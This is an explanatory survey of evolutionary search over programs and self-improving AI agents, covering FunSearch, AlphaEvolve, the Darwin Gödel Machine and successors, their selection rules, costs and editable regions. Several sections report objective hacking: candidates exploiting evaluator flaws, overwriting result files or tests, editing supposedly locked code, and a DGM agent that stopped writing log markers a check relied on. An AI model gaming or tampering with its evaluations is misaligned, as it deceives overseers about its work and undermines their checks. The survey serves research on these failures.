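# Evaluation budgets and objective hacking in evolutionary search over code and AI agents

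## What is evolutionary search over code and agents?

Evolutionary search over code is a way of designing programs automatically. A large language model rewrites a program, other software runs and scores the result, and the model then rewrites the versions that scored well. This cycle repeats between a dozen and about a million times. Researchers first used the method to find mathematical constructions and better algorithms. They have since applied it to AI agents, which are programs that give a language model instructions and tools, such as a command line or a file editor, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps.

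Evolutionary search over programs is older than language models. Classical evolutionary computation altered candidate solutions at random and kept the fitter ones, but most random changes to a program break it. A language model makes changes that usually run and often make sense. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that combined the two approaches. The model generated ideas and an automatic check filtered out the wrong ones, and later systems have kept this division of labour.

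### The loop and its parts

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) lists four parts of an evolutionary coding agent: a task with a scoring procedure that a computer can run, a store of programs, one or more language models that write changes, and a rule for choosing which stored programs to build on.

The language model is the **proposer**. It receives a prompt containing one or more earlier programs, usually with their scores, and returns either an edit or a complete new version. Each program or agent that the search generates and scores is a **candidate**. The proposer can also be several models; *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of them that edits code directly.

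The **evaluator** is the code, tests or benchmark that scores each candidate. For a mathematical problem, it may be a short function that runs the program and measures the object it produces. For an agent, it is more often a set of programming tasks, and the score is the share the agent solves. This score is noisy because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

The search stores scored candidates in an **archive** and picks parents for new candidates from it. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or produce invalid output. Most selection rules favour high scores but give weaker programs some chance of being picked, since a mediocre program may lead to a good one. A candidate's **lineage** is the chain of parents from the starting program to that candidate.

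Most searches may change only part of the code, called the **editable region**. The rest typically loads data, enforces constraints or computes the score. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, divides a program into immutable and mutable blocks, with a pair of comment lines around the mutable code. In Google Cloud's beginner's exercise, those lines enclose a simple method for arranging circles in rings.

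The **evaluation budget** is the number of candidates scored in a run, together with the tests and compute used on each. A run can score more candidates by testing each one less, which makes runs hard to compare. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) proposes using tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes, as the common unit instead.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to search for programs when the goal is a mathematical object, such as a large graph or a dense packing. First, many mathematically interesting objects have short descriptions as code, so a search among programs favours structured objects over messy near-misses. Second, the program can itself be a search procedure, which the evaluator runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores by the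 best object it finds. One slow, expensive call to a language model then starts an inexpensive computation that may try millions of objects.

In most of these systems, the proposer's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, stay the same for the whole run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that update a model from methods that update its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. It describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, updates its scaffold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran it on frozen models and left retraining to future work. Such a run improves code, which a person can read, compare with its parent version and undo.

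### A packing program, round by round

Circle packing is a convenient example because the score is easy to compute. The task is to place a given number of circles in a square with side length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r lies inside the square if x and y are both between r and 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. Four circles of radius 0.25, one in each quarter of the square, satisfy both conditions and score 1.

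*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a small search on this problem that cost $27.72. Each candidate was a complete packing program, which had up to 120 seconds for each of twelve versions of the task, ranging from 26 to 114 circles. A checker that shared no code with the candidates tested every packing for overlaps and recomputed the radii. The score was the total over all twelve versions.

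| Round | What the new program did | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting program: many fresh attempts, each improved by a standard optimizer | 59.39 | Starting point |
| 1 | Disturbed the best packing so far and improved it again, without restarting | 59.49 | Kept |
| 2 | Varied its moves and held a pool of good packings | 59.66 | Kept |
| 6 | Tore out part of a packing and rebuilt it | 59.96 | Rejected, no gain on the 59.96 already reached |

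The score determines whether the new program replaces the old one. It also goes into the next prompt, along with a list of recent ideas and their results. Once the run has started, the loop has no other measure of whether a change helped.

Sander's system is simpler than most because its archive holds a single champion. Of the fourteen rounds after the start, eight produced a new champion, five produced a program that failed to beat the old one, and one produced no usable code. The final program's lineage is therefore eight steps long. The run set new records for ten of the twelve versions, but the starting program had already beaten all ten old records. The search added about 1% to the total, nearly all of it in the first five rounds.

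Code can change more than these small gains suggest. Sharma's *OpenEvolve*, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, began a search for ways to pack 26 circles with a program that placed them in rings. Later versions used staggered rows, and the last one used a numerical optimizer to solve the whole problem.

### Goodhart's law and objective hacking

In the packing problem, the score is the goal itself, as long as the checker is correct. For most other tasks, the score is a proxy. For example, the share of benchmark problems an agent solves is a proxy for its usefulness as a programmer, and a search can raise that share without making the agent more useful.

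The general warning is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. In its original form, the law said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the economist Charles Goodhart made the remark about monetary policy in 1975, Keith Hoskin reworded it, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997.

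*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, two of which bear directly on search. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so choosing by the measure gives less of the goal than the measure suggests. The standard example is picking basketball players by height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, strong optimization leads to cases unlike the ones in which the correlation held. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because ordinary cases give no sign of them.

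El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization of the measure stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, and that long tails, where very large errors are not vanishingly rare, favour harm.

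Zhang and colleagues use the term **objective hacking** for raising the measured score in their setting without doing what the score was meant to measure. They liken it to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Neither definition refers to what the model intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example of reward hacking, a boat-racing game in which the trained player circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and never finished the course, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Training stored that habit in the player's weights, whereas in evolutionary search with a frozen proposer, the corresponding flaw ends up in the code that selection retains.

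### Three kinds that are easily confused

People use "hacking" to mean at least three things, and the 26-circle packing problem can illustrate each. Sharma aimed to match the best total, which is about 2.635.

*Exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.* Suppose the checker tests that every circle is inside the square but not that the circles don't overlap. A program can then stack 26 circles of radius 0.5 on the same centre and score 13. The program exploits an error in the scoring rule without tampering with anything. Georgiev and colleagues found real cases where a checker tested a condition such as positivity only at sample points, so a function could violate it between them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports another case. Its programs had to choose which entries to keep in a language model's working memory, but the evaluator never checked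 that the number kept was within the limit, and the search found a program that did no real selecting.

Some hacks change what the evaluator sees, so that even a good scoring rule receives false input. A packing program might overwrite the file of results or replace the function that measures distances. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, calls this tampering, which means changing the code or state behind a measurement instead of improving the solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists two common forms in software tasks: altering the test environment and altering the tests or expected answers. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's best-known hack, the agent stopped writing the log markers that a check relied on. The evaluator can also be a person. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human judgments of video clips, came to rest between the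 camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

A well-chosen editable region should prevent much of this, but only if the software enforces it. In a later run of the memory experiment, a candidate gained its score by changing code that was supposed to be locked. The framework marked the boundary with comments but did not enforce it when applying edits.

*Overfitting to the test cases.* A program may correctly solve the cases that determine its score but do worse on others. For instance, it might contain stored coordinates for 26 circles and fail on 27. This is a problem if the user wants a general packing program, but not if they only want the best packing of 26 circles. Thaman's benchmark covers the blatant version, in which an agent hard-codes the answers to visible tests. Overfitting also arises without hard-coding, because the best of many noisy scores is partly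 due to luck.

Pelleriti and colleagues measured overfitting by rescoring programs from competitive-programming runs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four search systems overfit on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests. Another lost 1,610, although its public score had gone up.

The boundaries are not sharp. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, but they call the line between them fuzzy. The remedies differ, though. A held-out test, which plays no part in the search, can expose overfitting, but if it uses the same faulty overlap check, a stack of circles will still score 13 points.

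### Why the size of the budget matters

Developers usually test and correct a model's behaviour before they release it. Evolutionary search later selects among the model's outputs without changing its weights. Testing the model alone may therefore miss very rare behaviour that a search would find and keep.

Even a rare hack is likely to appear if a search evaluates enough candidates. If each candidate independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a hack that the evaluator rewards, the chance that a run of N candidates includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N. That is less than 1% for 80 candidates, the length of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs, and about 63% for 10,000. For a million, roughly the number of samples behind FunSearch's results, it is practically certain. Real candidates are not independent, since they descend from one another and the feedback in the prompt can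 steer the proposer towards or away from a hack, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance can grow.

A person who gets an absurd packing program from a model can throw it away, but a search with a faulty evaluator ranks it first and uses it to generate more like it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population until the rest of the search is worthless. Zhang and colleagues worry more broadly that when agents modify themselves and the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

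There is less evidence so far for slow drift of that sort than for sudden finds. In the 121 runs of 100 rounds that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, the winning program's lineage had a median length of only six steps on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most of the budget went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. At that scale, a larger budget mainly provides more samples from the proposer, and the more immediate risk is a rare bad candidate with a high score. Gradual change over many generations would need longer lineages than these runs produced.

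## How do the main systems work, and what may each one change?

FunSearch, the earliest of the main systems, let a language model rewrite one short function. The newest systems let an agent rewrite almost all of its own code, including the part that decides what to rewrite next. All of them propose candidates, score them and select among them, but they differ in how they choose parents and which code can be changed. The last difference matters for objective hacking because a program can tamper only with what it can reach, although it can exploit a flaw in the evaluator without access to it.

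### One function inside a fixed skeleton

A FunSearch user writes an evaluator and, ideally, a skeleton. The skeleton is a program that builds a solution step by step and calls a separate function to make the key decision at each step. The language model rewrites only that function.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues applied this to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings, with every digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The aim is to make the collection as large as possible. The skeleton starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the highest-priority string that doesn't break the rule. The evolving function takes a string and returns its priority.

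The search began with a function that gives every string the same priority. If ties go to the smallest string, the program for two digits accepts 00 and 01, rejects 02 because 00, 01 and 02 together would break the rule, and then accepts 10 and 11. Four strings is the most possible. The same procedure with n digits accepts exactly the strings that contain no 2, so for eight digits it finds 2^8 = 256. The best function that FunSearch evolved finds 512, more than anyone had found before.

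Because the skeleton tests the rule before adding a string, a poor priority function produces a small cap set but not an invalid one, unless it interferes with the surrounding program. Sander's circle-packing programs had no such protection, so a separate checker had to look for overlaps. The skeleton rules out every program that doesn't build its solution this way, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues still got better results with it. Without a skeleton, the model uses samples to recreate familiar code, and any mistake in that code ruins the whole program.

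Each FunSearch prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, with the lower-scoring one first. FunSearch names them version 0 and version 1 and adds an empty header for version 2, which the model completes. The numbering makes the task look like continuing a series of improvements. Two earlier versions worked better than one, and adding more helped little.

The archive is divided into several islands, separate populations that all start from the same program. For each prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random, takes both earlier functions from it and stores the result there. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It then restarts each one with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island, so populations stuck on a mediocre idea get replaced.

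Within an island, FunSearch groups programs with identical scores on every test input. It picks a group with a probability that rises exponentially with the group's score, then favours shorter programs within it. Grouping prevents many near-copies of one solution from crowding out a program with different strengths.

People sometimes changed the search space between runs. On a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues read an evolved function and noticed that it treated certain positions in the string alike. They then restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, which allowed the search to handle much larger cases. FunSearch could not make such a change itself because it could not edit the skeleton.

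### Larger programs, and programs that search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) presented as a step from evolving single functions to evolving entire codebases, uses two models as proposers. The faster Gemini Flash supplies a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies more considered suggestions. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the user starts with working code that could perform better and specifies the metrics for judging it.

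The user also marks the blocks that the models may edit, so the size of the editable region varies by task. Marking a single function creates a setup much like FunSearch. If the user marks the whole construction of a solution, the models have more freedom, but the user loses the guarantee that a skeleton provides. The evaluator must then check every condition that a valid solution has to meet. Researchers are no longer the only users who have to ensure this, because AlphaEvolve is now generally available on Google Cloud, as Google engineer Tamulevičius announced.

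In AlphaEvolve's search mode, which Georgiev and colleagues used for many of their mathematical problems, each candidate is itself a search program. For circle packing, such a candidate might shift circles at random, keep the shifts that improve the packing and stop when its time runs out, whereas an ordinary candidate might compute the position of every circle from a formula.

This creates two nested searches, in which the language model improves the search program and the search program improves the packing. Both optimize the same score, so any gap in the scoring rule is exposed to far more attempts than there are candidate programs. The inner search may well come across an object that breaks the rules only between the points a checker samples, even if the language model never proposed exploiting that gap.

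### A fixed agent that writes other agents

Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, applied the loop to AI agents. Its proposer is a meta-agent, an agent that writes other agents. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the meta-agent writes a new agent as code, a benchmark scores that agent, and the meta-agent uses the result to write the next one. The new agents can differ in their prompts, their tools and the order in which they carry out the steps of a task.

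The meta-agent does not change during the search. It has more examples when it writes the hundredth agent than when it writes the first, but its own ability to write agents does not improve. If the search discovers an agent that programs very well, that agent solves benchmark tasks but does not design later agents.

The DGM removes this division by having each parent modify itself, a difference of one line in its pseudocode. Zhang and colleagues also built a version that imitates ADAS, in which the original agent modifies every parent. That version improved early in the run and then levelled off.

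### An agent that rewrites its own code

The DGM takes its name from the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites its own software only after proving that the change is beneficial. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the software it can rewrite includes the part that searches for proofs. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, because even an obviously useful tool may confuse a particular model. The DGM therefore makes the change and then tests it.

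The starting agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a frozen language model with a command line and a file editor, and the editor can only display or overwrite whole files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
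3. The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
5. If the child still works, it joins the archive.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The design depends on using programming tasks. Editing an agent's code is also a programming task, so a child that scores higher should be better at producing children.

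For example, one change on the way to the best SWE-bench agent added code that checks whether the agent's finished solution is empty or alters only test files. If so, the code resets the project and starts again, for up to three attempts in all. Other changes gave the agent an editor that can show selected lines and replace a single passage.

The proposal in step 2 could carry part of an answer into the agent's code, because the prompt for o1 includes the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. The agent never sees these tests when it attempts the task. Zhang and colleagues instruct o1 to propose improvements that would help with any project, and they found no memorized solutions when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand.

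The parent's log is also not fully independent of the agent, because the code that sets up logging is in the agent's main file, which is editable. An edit to that code would not change the benchmark score, which comes from running tests on the agent's solution, but it could change what o1 reads when it looks for the next improvement.

### How the DGM picks a parent

The DGM gives each agent a weight and picks parents at random in proportion to their weights:

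weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

The score is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved, from 0 to 1. The left-hand factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for low scores, equals one half at a score of 0.5 and approaches 1 for high scores. The right-hand factor reduces the weight of agents that already have children able to edit code. If the archive held only these three agents, their weights and chances would be as follows.

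| Agent | Score | Working children | Sigmoid | Factor for children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 77% |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 1/5 | 0.10 | 15% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 7% |

A and B have the same score, but A is five times as likely to become a parent because it has no children yet. C scores the same as the DGM's starting agent did on SWE-bench, and it still has a real chance of being chosen. If A produced ten working children, its weight would fall to 0.045, slightly below C's.

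Under this rule, the same gain in score increases a weak agent's weight by a much larger factor than a strong agent's. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the weight by more than ten, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 less than doubles it.

Broken children don't count against their parent, so a parent whose edits mostly fail keeps its full weight and the search may return to it repeatedly. Agents with a perfect score cannot become parents, so an agent that reached one by a trick would leave no descendants, but one that used a trick to rise from 0.2 to 0.5 would gain a large advantage.

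### Staged tests and entry to the archive

Testing every child on a whole benchmark would take a lot of compute, so the DGM tests promising agents more thoroughly than weak ones. On SWE-bench, a child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

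Of the first 60 tasks, 35 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and 25 from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. Zhang and colleagues took the 50 second-stage tasks from an existing subset designed to represent the full benchmark. Even so, for most agents the score measures success at fixing problems in those two projects.

On Polyglot, a child agent must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks before it attempts another 50. Chance has a large effect on the result of such a small test. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, will pass by solving at least five about 37% of the time.

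The standard for entering the archive is far lower than that for extra tests. A child only has to run and be able to edit code; it need not beat its parent or reach any particular score. In the SWE-bench experiment, about half of the children met this standard, and the DGM discarded the rest.

Keeping weak but functioning agents lets the search recover from a bad step. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have cut this lineage off. But the archive also offers little protection against undesirable changes, because a child can enter with any behaviour that leaves its ability to edit code intact.

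### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM treats an agent's score as a sign of how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) questioned this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and designed a system (HGM) that uses the descendants' results directly. They borrowed the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. HGM divides the total number of tests passed by the agents in a clade by the total number they took.

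The two rules can favor different agents. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent P solves 12, and its two children solve 30 and 33, so the success rate for P's clade is 75 out of 180, or 0.42. Agent Q solves 27, and its only child solves 15, so the rate for Q's clade is 42 out of 120, or 0.35. HGM favors P because P's clade has the higher rate. The DGM uses the parents' own scores, 0.20 for P and 0.45 for Q, and gives Q about twelve times the weight of P.

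HGM chooses a clade by Thompson sampling. For each clade, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the clade's rate, then picks the clade with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when there have been few tests and narrow when there have been many, so a clade with few tests is sometimes picked even if its rate isn't the highest. As the budget runs out, HGM narrows the distributions so that it increasingly picks the clades with the highest rates.

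HGM also separates testing from reproduction. The DGM tests each new child on a batch of tasks as soon as it creates it, even if the child fails nine in a row and an older agent looks more promising. HGM decides at every step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task. In the main experiments, it created a new agent whenever the archive held no more than N^0.6 agents, where N is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

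Wang and colleagues checked their premise by comparing each method's guiding measure with the best result among an agent's descendants. In runs on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the DGM and 0.778 for HGM when measurements based on more tests counted for more. When all agents counted equally, the correlations were closer, at 0.406 and 0.512. On Polyglot, HGM had a clear advantage under both weightings. These results support the view that an agent's own score is a weak guide to its potential, but the size of HGM's advantage on SWE-bench depends on the weighting. HGM's best final agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks and the DGM's best solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks.

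At the end of a run, HGM chooses its winner by a percentile of each agent's estimated success rate instead of by the raw rate. With a low percentile, an agent that passed a handful of tests cannot beat one with a long, solid record. This was useful because HGM runs many tests at once and easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their success rates fell quickly.

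Like the DGM, HGM may change the agent's prompts, tools and control logic, but not the model's weights. Its agents made edits that were hard to follow. One rewrote its procedure so that a single instruction led to several rounds of self-modification. Many saved their edits in a file, then recorded later changes to that file in another file of the same kind, producing records of edits to records of edits. Wang and colleagues found these mind-bending to read, so even the complete record that a self-editing agent leaves may be hard for a person to understand.

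### Sharing experience between branches

In both the DGM and HGM, a child learns only from its own ancestors. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes most of what a search discovers, since a good tool in one branch never reaches the others. Its system, GEA, picks a group of parents (two in the experiments) and lets each one draw on the whole group's experience.

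GEA ranks agents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. An agent's novelty is how much the set of tasks it solved differs from the sets solved by the four most similar agents. An agent with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One with a score of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so it ranks higher despite its lower score because the set of tasks it solved is more unusual.

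The two highest-ranked agents always become the parents, whereas the DGM selects parents randomly and gives every agent without a perfect score some chance. If an agent solves exactly the same tasks as four others, its novelty and rank are both zero, however high its score.

In GEA, each parent contributes its past code changes, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the result. Both parents receive the combined material, decide on improvements and produce one child each. To enter the archive, a child must run and show basic coding ability, a test much like the DGM's. On SWE-bench, GEA discards agents that solve none of the first 10 tasks, tests the others on 50, and runs only the top two on the full benchmark.

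Weng and colleagues report that GEA reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, against 56.7% for their own version of the DGM with the same number of agents. Anyone who finds a strange piece of code in the DGM can trace it back through a single chain of parents, but in GEA the idea may have come from the other member of a parent group, so the search must also include the shared material. Sharing could also spread a harmful shortcut between branches in the same way as a useful tool.

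Other self-editing agents change themselves while running, rather than between generations. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem, and Gödel Agent, which alters its own program as that program runs.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM's agents can rewrite themselves, but they cannot rewrite step 2 of the loop, in which o1 proposes an improvement in response to a fixed prompt. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this step as a bottleneck. The prompt is about coding agents, so it gives poor guidance on other tasks. And outside programming, an agent that gets better at its task, such as writing poetry, doesn't necessarily get better at editing code.

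DGM-Hyperagents puts two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work that the benchmark scores, and the meta-agent can modify any of the program, including its own code. The meta-agent's first instruction is only to modify any part of the codebase. It has access to earlier agents, their results, and the number of rounds remaining.

The runs covered tasks such as predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. The meta-agents developed procedures that nobody had given them. One wrote a module to record scores across generations and calculate whether they were rising. Another kept notes between rounds. In one note, it attributed a recent version's 94% acceptance rate for papers to an overcorrection in the previous round and planned stricter criteria for rejection.

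When moved to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, evolved meta-agents produced much better task agents within 50 rounds than the original meta-agent did. The improvement procedure had therefore become better in a way that carried over to other tasks. In ADAS the procedure cannot improve at all, and in the DGM only the part that carries out the proposals can.

Parent selection follows the DGM's formula, except that the sigmoid's midpoint is the average of the three highest scores so far instead of a fixed 0.5. With the fixed midpoint, two childless agents that score 0.8 and 0.9 have almost equal weights of 0.95 and 0.98. If the midpoint has risen to 0.9, their weights are 0.27 and 0.50. Selection therefore still clearly favors higher-scoring agents as the whole archive improves. Agents with perfect scores also remain eligible as parents.

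### Where the editable region ends

None of these systems is allowed to edit its evaluator, the weights of its language models, or its rules for choosing parents, except that Hyperagents could change the parent-selection rules in a preliminary experiment. Dream-RSI, by contrast, improves its strategy for exploring and leaves the underlying coding agent unchanged, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*.

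The published descriptions of what the DGM may change don't quite agree. In their safety discussion, Zhang and colleagues limit changes to the agent's own Python code, but their ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses", the software that runs the tests. The pseudocode supports the narrower limit, since it treats the benchmark as a fixed input and has each agent modify only itself.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator and parent selection fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. They see letting agents change more of the system as a direction for future work, but note that every real system has some fixed part, such as its hardware or its objective.

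Even when an evaluator cannot be changed, its results depend on what the candidate supplies. In FunSearch's cap set search, the candidate supplies one number per string, and the skeleton does everything else. In the DGM, the candidate supplies a whole software patch, and any additional check that reads the agent's logs relies on text that editable code produces. As the editable region grows, more of the evaluator's evidence comes from the program it is evaluating.

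| System | Editable region | What writes the changes | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One function | A language model | Skeleton, evaluator, parent selection, model weights |
| AlphaEvolve | The blocks of code that the user marks | Two language models | Unmarked code, evaluator, parent selection, model weights |
| ADAS | The prompts, tools and workflow of new agents | A fixed meta-agent | Meta-agent, benchmark, model weights |
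| DGM | The agent's own code | The parent, following a proposal from o1 | Proposal step, benchmark, archive rule, parent selection, model weights |
| HGM | The agent's own code | The parent | Benchmark, rules for testing and parent selection, model weights |
| GEA | The agent's own code | Each parent, using the group's shared experience | Benchmark, archive rule, parent selection, model weights |
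| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta-agent | The parent's own meta-agent | Evaluator, task data, number of rounds, parent selection (in the main experiments), model weights |

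## How many candidates do they evaluate, and at what cost?

In one experiment, FunSearch scored about two million programs for roughly $1,000. The DGM scored 80 agents on SWE-bench for about $22,000. Each DGM candidate cost about half a million times as much because a coding agent needs hours to work through a set of software problems, while FunSearch can test a short function in seconds.

Both figures count **outer evaluations**, in which the evaluator scores a candidate the search generated. A candidate may also perform **inner evaluations** while it runs, trying many options and keeping the best, but neither figure includes these. A packing program that tries 100,000 arrangements and returns one therefore counts as one outer evaluation.

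### Millions of short programs

The two million programs came from a search for an admissible set, a collection of strings from which mathematicians can build very large cap sets. This one, I(15, 10), has 3,003 members when complete. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating the experiment would take two days on 15 graphics processors, each running a copy of the open model StarCoder, and five servers with 32 evaluators each. That would cost $800 to $1,400 at Google Cloud's prices and use 250 to 500 kWh of electricity, about 0.5% of the energy used to train StarCoder. Each program would take an evaluator about 14 seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

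This estimate covers a single run, which may not find the complete set. Two of five runs found it with Codey, FunSearch's default model, but none of five did with StarCoder, the model in the cost estimate. If a Codey run cost as much as a StarCoder run, finding one complete set would take 2.5 runs on average, or about five million programs and $2,000 to $3,500.

The eight-dimensional cap set was harder, and only 4 of 140 runs found the record set of 512 strings. If each run scored a million programs, the 140 runs scored 140 million in total, and counting only one successful run would leave out nearly all of them. On an easier task, fitting items into as few containers as possible, all ten runs beat the two standard methods.

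Evaluating many candidates achieves little if the proposals are poor. Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the language model with hand-designed random edits, and even after more than 50 million programs, every run fell more than 240 members short of the complete admissible set.

### Thousands of programs that run their own searches

Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which FunSearch uses millions of samples from its language model, while thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve does not necessarily use less computation, because the same comparison shows that it can evaluate a candidate for hours on many processors at once, whereas FunSearch needs an evaluator that finishes within 20 minutes on one processor.

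Georgiev and colleagues tested how parallel work affects the cost of improving a known bound in mathematical analysis. They varied the number of threads, which are workers that call the language model and test its programs in parallel. They ran 100 experiments with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10 and 10 with 20, so each setting had 200 threads in total. The results were noisy, but runs with more threads beat the known bound sooner and needed more model calls to do it, so they evaluated more candidates for the same result.

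The cost also depends on the model. On the same problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared 50 experiments using a cheap model with 20 using an expensive one, which cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result, but if the calls were of similar length, it cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much. Running the cheapest model many times was the most economical way to beat the bound, and the model calls cost a few dollars in total.

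On a harder problem, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety. A user who switches to a cheaper model may spend less and evaluate more candidates, so spending doesn't reliably indicate how many candidates were evaluated.

AlphaEvolve ran its candidate programs in search mode on these problems, so most of its attempts were made by the programs as they searched. At 100 seconds each, a thousand programs would need about 28 hours of processor time and could examine billions of objects. Each new program starts from the best object found so far, so its score depends partly on what earlier programs achieved.

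One evolved program in *EvoAlloc* (2026) packs 26 circles into a square, starting from five layouts. It makes up to 35,000 small changes to each layout, refines the result, and returns the best of the five packings. The evaluator checks only that packing, after the program has made up to 175,000 inner evaluations.

Not all of those attempts test the evaluator. If the program rejects overlapping circles itself, its inner search will never reveal that the evaluator does not check for them. But if the program uses a copy of the evaluator's faulty scoring rule, any of the 175,000 attempts could find the flaw and steer the rest of the search towards it.

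### Dozens of agents

Searches over agents evaluate fewer candidates because testing an agent requires many calls to a language model. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) reports that one ADAS run costs about $500 on a set of visual puzzles and about $300 on reasoning questions. If a new agent produces errors during testing, the meta-agent can revise it up to five times, so one candidate may go through six versions of the code.

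*Gödel Agent* (2024) reports a much lower cost of about $15 for 30 rounds of self-improvement on four sets of questions. Most of that went to having the model reread the agent's growing record of its earlier steps.

The DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks for 80 agents. Two agents were in progress at a time, so each took a little over eight hours on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 tasks costs $350. At that rate, testing all 80 on 60 tasks would have cost $28,000, more than the $22,000 they report for the whole run.

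The staged tests explain the difference. Only 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. If the other 39 stopped after their first 10 tasks, the run included 41 × 60 + 39 × 10 = 2,850 tests of one agent on one task. At $350 for 60 tasks, these would cost about $16,600. The remaining $5,400 would have to cover proposing and writing the changes, plus the extra 140 tasks that the best agents attempted, at about $820 per agent.

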